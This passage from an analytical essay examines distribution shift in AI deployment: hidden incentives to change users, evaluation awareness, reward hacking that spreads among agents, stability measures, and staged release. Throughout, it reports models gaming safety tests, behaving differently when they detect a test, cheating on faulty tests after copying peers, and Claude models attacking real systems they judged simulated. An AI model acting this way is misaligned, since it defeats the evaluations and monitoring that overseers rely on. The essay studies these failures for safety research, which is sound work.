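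An algorithm may have an incentive to change its users but never act on it. If training rewards only the current click, the algorithm gains nothing from effects that appear later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *hidden* and show that a change to the training procedure can reveal it.

In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. The agent's training counts only the current reward, so it should never cooperate. Agents with ordinary policy-gradient training almost never did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, many agents learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from immediate reward, but the selection between agents favored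 those that had improved their own future. Cooperation here stands for any influence on the future, harmless or not, that the designer meant to exclude.

A company could create the same kind of selection without noticing. Suppose it trains several versions of a chatbot on immediate ratings and keeps whichever retains the most users after a month. A version that makes users dependent on it would have an advantage, even though no training signal rewarded dependence.

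Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it more accurate, but users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. The extra drift occurred only in learners with accuracy above 60%. In weaker ones, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, so a developer who had studied only weak learners would have wrongly predicted less drift in stronger ones. The researchers built the drift into the simulated users, so the experiment doesn't show how easily real users change.

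One remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners among copies of the environment so that each learner's influence mostly benefits other learners. It worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender. Auto-induced shift isn't always harmful. Krueger and colleagues point out that a collision alarm is supposed to prevent the collisions it warns about. A limit on the total shift would therefore rule out some of the benefits of deployment, and developers need to know which effects on people are acceptable as well as how large they are.

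### Tests that a model can recognize

Developers who can't predict a shift can still try to test how a system handles it. The result applies to deployment only if the model can't tell the test from real use. Let $m_{\text{test}}$ and $m_{\text{real}}$ be the rates at which a model misbehaves in each. If the best possible detector could identify which setting an input came from with accuracy $a$, given equal numbers of both, then

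$$|m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{test}}| \le 2a - 1.$$

If a model can tell tests from real use with accuracy $a$ of 55%, little better than guessing, its rates of misbehavior in the two settings can differ by at most 10 percentage points. At 95%, a model that never misbehaves in tests could misbehave in up to 90% of real cases. Developers can't use their own detector's accuracy for $a$, because the model may notice clues that the detector misses.

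The rates can differ even if the model isn't deceptive. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes a deceptive model, which behaves well in training to avoid modification and pursues its own objective later. But a model without such a plan could also be careless in a test because it believes nobody can get hurt.

Developers could disguise their tests better, but that may not work for long. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months. Developers could instead monitor real use, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al.,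 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This doesn't show how well the model distinguishes tests from real use, which also depends on how often the same thing happens in real use. If the rate were 43% there too, the awareness would carry no information about the setting, whereas if it were 3%, the bound above would have to be at least 40 percentage points. The paper also notes that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model's behavior better or worse.

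Two experiments suggest that the direction of the gap between behavior in tests and in deployment varies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative result from adding one line to a task on which models tend to cheat. The line told them that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct objective changed their success rates substantially, and telling them an incorrect one changed the rates substantially in the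 opposite direction.

The results may be compatible, since the line peralice added also contained a hint about what the benchmark measured. On this reading, a model's behavior depends less on whether it believes it is being tested than on what it believes the test rewards. The gap would then be hard to correct for, because different tests would err in different directions.

A model can also mistake real use for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the conditions of the hacking exercise and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Anthropic then searched about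 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, so such incidents seem rare, though the search relied on another model and may have missed some.

The best response to this problem is to measure the gap by comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise lists monitoring and simulations of deployment alongside fixed tests. The comparison works for situations that are common in real use, but it can't be made for rare, high-stakes decisions, where developers have few or no real cases and depend most on tests.

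### Other agents in the environment

A test of one agent can also miss what the same agent does in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at passing specific tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

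The table shows results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents working in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code from earlier rounds, labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it.

| Situation | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before the record had any entries | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

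The 33% came mainly from a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The effect behind the 94% appeared in more than one model. In a later experiment, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had access to a cheat, so this susceptibility isn't inevitable.

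Correcting the record afterward helped only partly. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then had access to these cheats still cheated. Other agents learn a working method from a cheat even when it has a label meant to discourage its use.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors. One agent in each network always cheated and 64 were always honest. Among the rest, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. This comparison probably overstates how much agents copied each other, because a problem that makes cheating easy would lead neighbors to cheat independently. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of agents cheated, or about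 21 per network. Most of them could not have copied the planted cheater, which had only six neighbors. Some may have cheated because they saw honest neighbors fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty.

Even so, a rough calculation with these rates shows why groups can shift quickly. Let $x_t$ be the share of the free agents who cheat in round $t$. If neighbors cheat independently and a quarter of all agents are always honest,

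$$x_{t+1} = 0.02 + 0.42\,\big[1 - (1 - 0.75\,x_t)^6\big].$$

Starting from 11%, the share rises to 33% after three rounds, close to the 30% that Vaid observed, and levels off near 39%. If only 10% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, instead of 44%, the share would level off at about 3%. So cutting each agent's susceptibility to about a quarter would cut cheating in the group to about a twelfth. Conversely, a slightly more susceptible model could behave much worse in a large group than tests of single agents would suggest.

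Warnings limited the spread of cheating. When the honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% without the messages. In small teams, however, 82% still cheated after a warning if the record already contained an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. The cheating didn't persist when the network agents moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. In another experiment, however, 70% of agents who had encountered an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record.

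Developers can reply that group behavior is as testable as individual behavior, citing Vaid's experiments as an example. A developer could include cheating teammates in training, so that the model meets this kind of shift before deployment. But this covers only the kinds of influence someone thought to include, and in deployment the other agents may come from other companies.

### How small a shift would cause a failure

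Instead of guessing how large the shift will be, a developer can calculate how large it would have to be to cause unacceptable harm. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's *stability* as the smallest shift that pushes its average cost up to a threshold $y$. If $P$ is the current distribution and $R$ the cost, such as the error on one example, the stability is

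$$I_y(P) = \inf_Q \big\{ D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \ge y \big\} = \sup_{\lambda} \big\{ \lambda y - \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}] \big\}.$$

The second expression is easy to estimate because it needs only the observed costs and a search over one number, $\lambda$. The most damaging shift of a given size multiplies each case's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$. This is the same exponential tilting that turns a starting model into an RLHF policy, with cost in place of reward.

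The advantage is that people usually find it easier to say how much error they can tolerate than how large a KL divergence to expect. Namkoong and colleagues describe two models trained on 2015 data to predict who uses healthcare. The models were almost equally accurate on other 2015 data but diverged sharply in later years. Across the problems the researchers studied, the most stable designs kept performing well under a range of shifts.

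The measure also applies to RLHF, where developers can control the KL divergence. If the reward model's errors on the starting model's answers follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the stability for an average error of $y$ is $y - 1 - \log y$, which is 0.31 when the average error doubles. Any policy with a smaller KL divergence is certain to keep its average error below double the original. In the earlier length example, this guarantee would cover the policy trained at $\beta = 0.5$, which had a divergence of 0.18, but not the one trained at $\beta = 0.05$, which had a divergence of 18.

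Stability is harder to estimate for severe failures. The table continues the example with exponential costs. Namkoong and colleagues prove the best error rate that any estimator can guarantee for costs with tails of this kind. The table's last column follows from that rate, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Threshold, relative to the current average | Stability | Extra data needed to halve the estimation error |
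|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.31 | 4 times as much |
| 5 times | 2.39 | 32 times as much |
| 10 times | 6.70 | About 1,000 times as much |

Failures that never occurred in testing are a more serious problem. Suppose a system causes a disaster once in 10,000 cases, and the developer will tolerate up to one in 100. The true stability is 0.036, so a very small shift would be enough to exceed that limit. But a test of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no disasters, in which case the estimated stability would be infinite.

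The definition also excludes situations that had zero probability in the original distribution, because the KL divergence to any distribution that includes them is infinite. Namkoong and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, since the measure concerns costs, which can often take any value in a continuous range. Their argument is reasonable for waiting times or prediction errors, but less convincing for a new ability that makes possible a kind of harm with no precedent in the data. The measure is therefore useful for comparing systems when familiar situations become more or less frequent, but a high score isn't evidence of safety in new ones.

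### Releasing in stages and retraining

A staged release limits how much harm a new system can do before developers notice a problem. Suppose a system makes a serious error once in 100,000 tasks. In a full release, handling a million tasks a day, it would make about 70 such errors in the first week. If it handled only 1% of those tasks, it would make 0.7 errors on average that week, and developers would have an even chance of seeing at least one.

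The trial has to resemble the full release. A small trial reveals little about how agents behave in large groups, or how people change their behavior only once a system is widespread. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is in a trial.

Retraining can turn a slow, unlimited drift into a series of bounded shifts, and frequent retraining lets a designer rely more on a useful proxy. In the anchor regression example, the best weight on length was $1 + 2/(T+2)$, where $T$ was the largest squared shift. Suppose house style drifts by half a unit a month and each retraining starts from scratch on current data. If a company retrains every two months, the squared shift is at most 1 and the best weight is 1.67. If it retrains once a year, the squared shift can reach 36 and the best weight falls to 1.05.

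It also requires ratings that remain reliable as the system changes. If the system has learned to flatter its raters, retraining the reward model on their judgments would reduce its measured error without correcting the problem. And under Perdomo and colleagues' results, retraining could make the shifts larger instead of smaller if people respond strongly enough to each new model.

### When the first error is permanent

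Both methods learn from errors after they happen. Suppose each of ten releases has a 1% chance of a serious error. If each error delays a project by one month, the expected loss is a tenth of a month. If an error ends a project that would have lasted another 1,000 months, the expected loss is about 96 months. The average depends almost entirely on an outcome that will probably never occur in testing, as with the rare large shifts that made expected error infinite in the house-style example.

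A staged release doesn't help much here. If the error occurs once in 100,000 tasks, it will occur after about 100,000 tasks on average, whether that takes ten days in a trial or a few hours in a full release. A staged release helps only if the damage depends on how many people use the system, or if milder errors give a warning. Suppose the same flaw causes 100 recoverable errors for every permanent one. The chance that a permanent error comes before any recoverable one is about 1%, and developers who investigate every minor incident can probably fix the flaw in time. This is the strongest reason to expect gradual deployment to work even for severe risks. It doesn't apply if the flaw causes no minor incidents, as with a model that misbehaves only when it predicts it will succeed.

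Retraining has the same weakness, because the convergence theorem covers only where a sequence of models ends up. Reaching a stable model in the tenth round doesn't help if the second round has already caused permanent damage.

Asking for help can prevent even the first error. If asking a question causes a loss of $c$ and a wrong action causes a loss of $L$, the system should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above $c/L$. If $L$ is 10,000 times $c$, that threshold is 0.01%. A busy system with such a low threshold might ask so often that people stop reading the questions carefully.

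The system also has to notice that it is in an unfamiliar situation. If it overlooks one dangerous situation in 20, the chance of overlooking at least one is 40% after ten such situations and over 99% after a hundred. An agent with a proxy goal may get no signal, because its plan works as it predicted. Noticing the danger may not be enough. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Such a system would need training to stop and ask, as well as the ability to recognize when it should.

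The stability measure is also available before deployment, but it fails differently for permanent errors. A permanent catastrophe can't have occurred in the data, so the estimate leaves out the outcome that matters most.

Anthropic's risk report gives separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats, which makes sense because evidence of quick recovery supports only the argument about reversible ones. For irreversible actions, developers can instead limit what the system is able to do, for example by withholding internet access or requiring a person to approve each large payment. Such a limit holds however the model interprets its situation, and developers don't have to estimate the size of the shift. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its hacking exercise but no longer does so as standard. Like full invariance, these limits also block useful actions. They also have to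 work as intended. In Anthropic's four incidents, there was no internet connection according to the instructions, but there actually was one.
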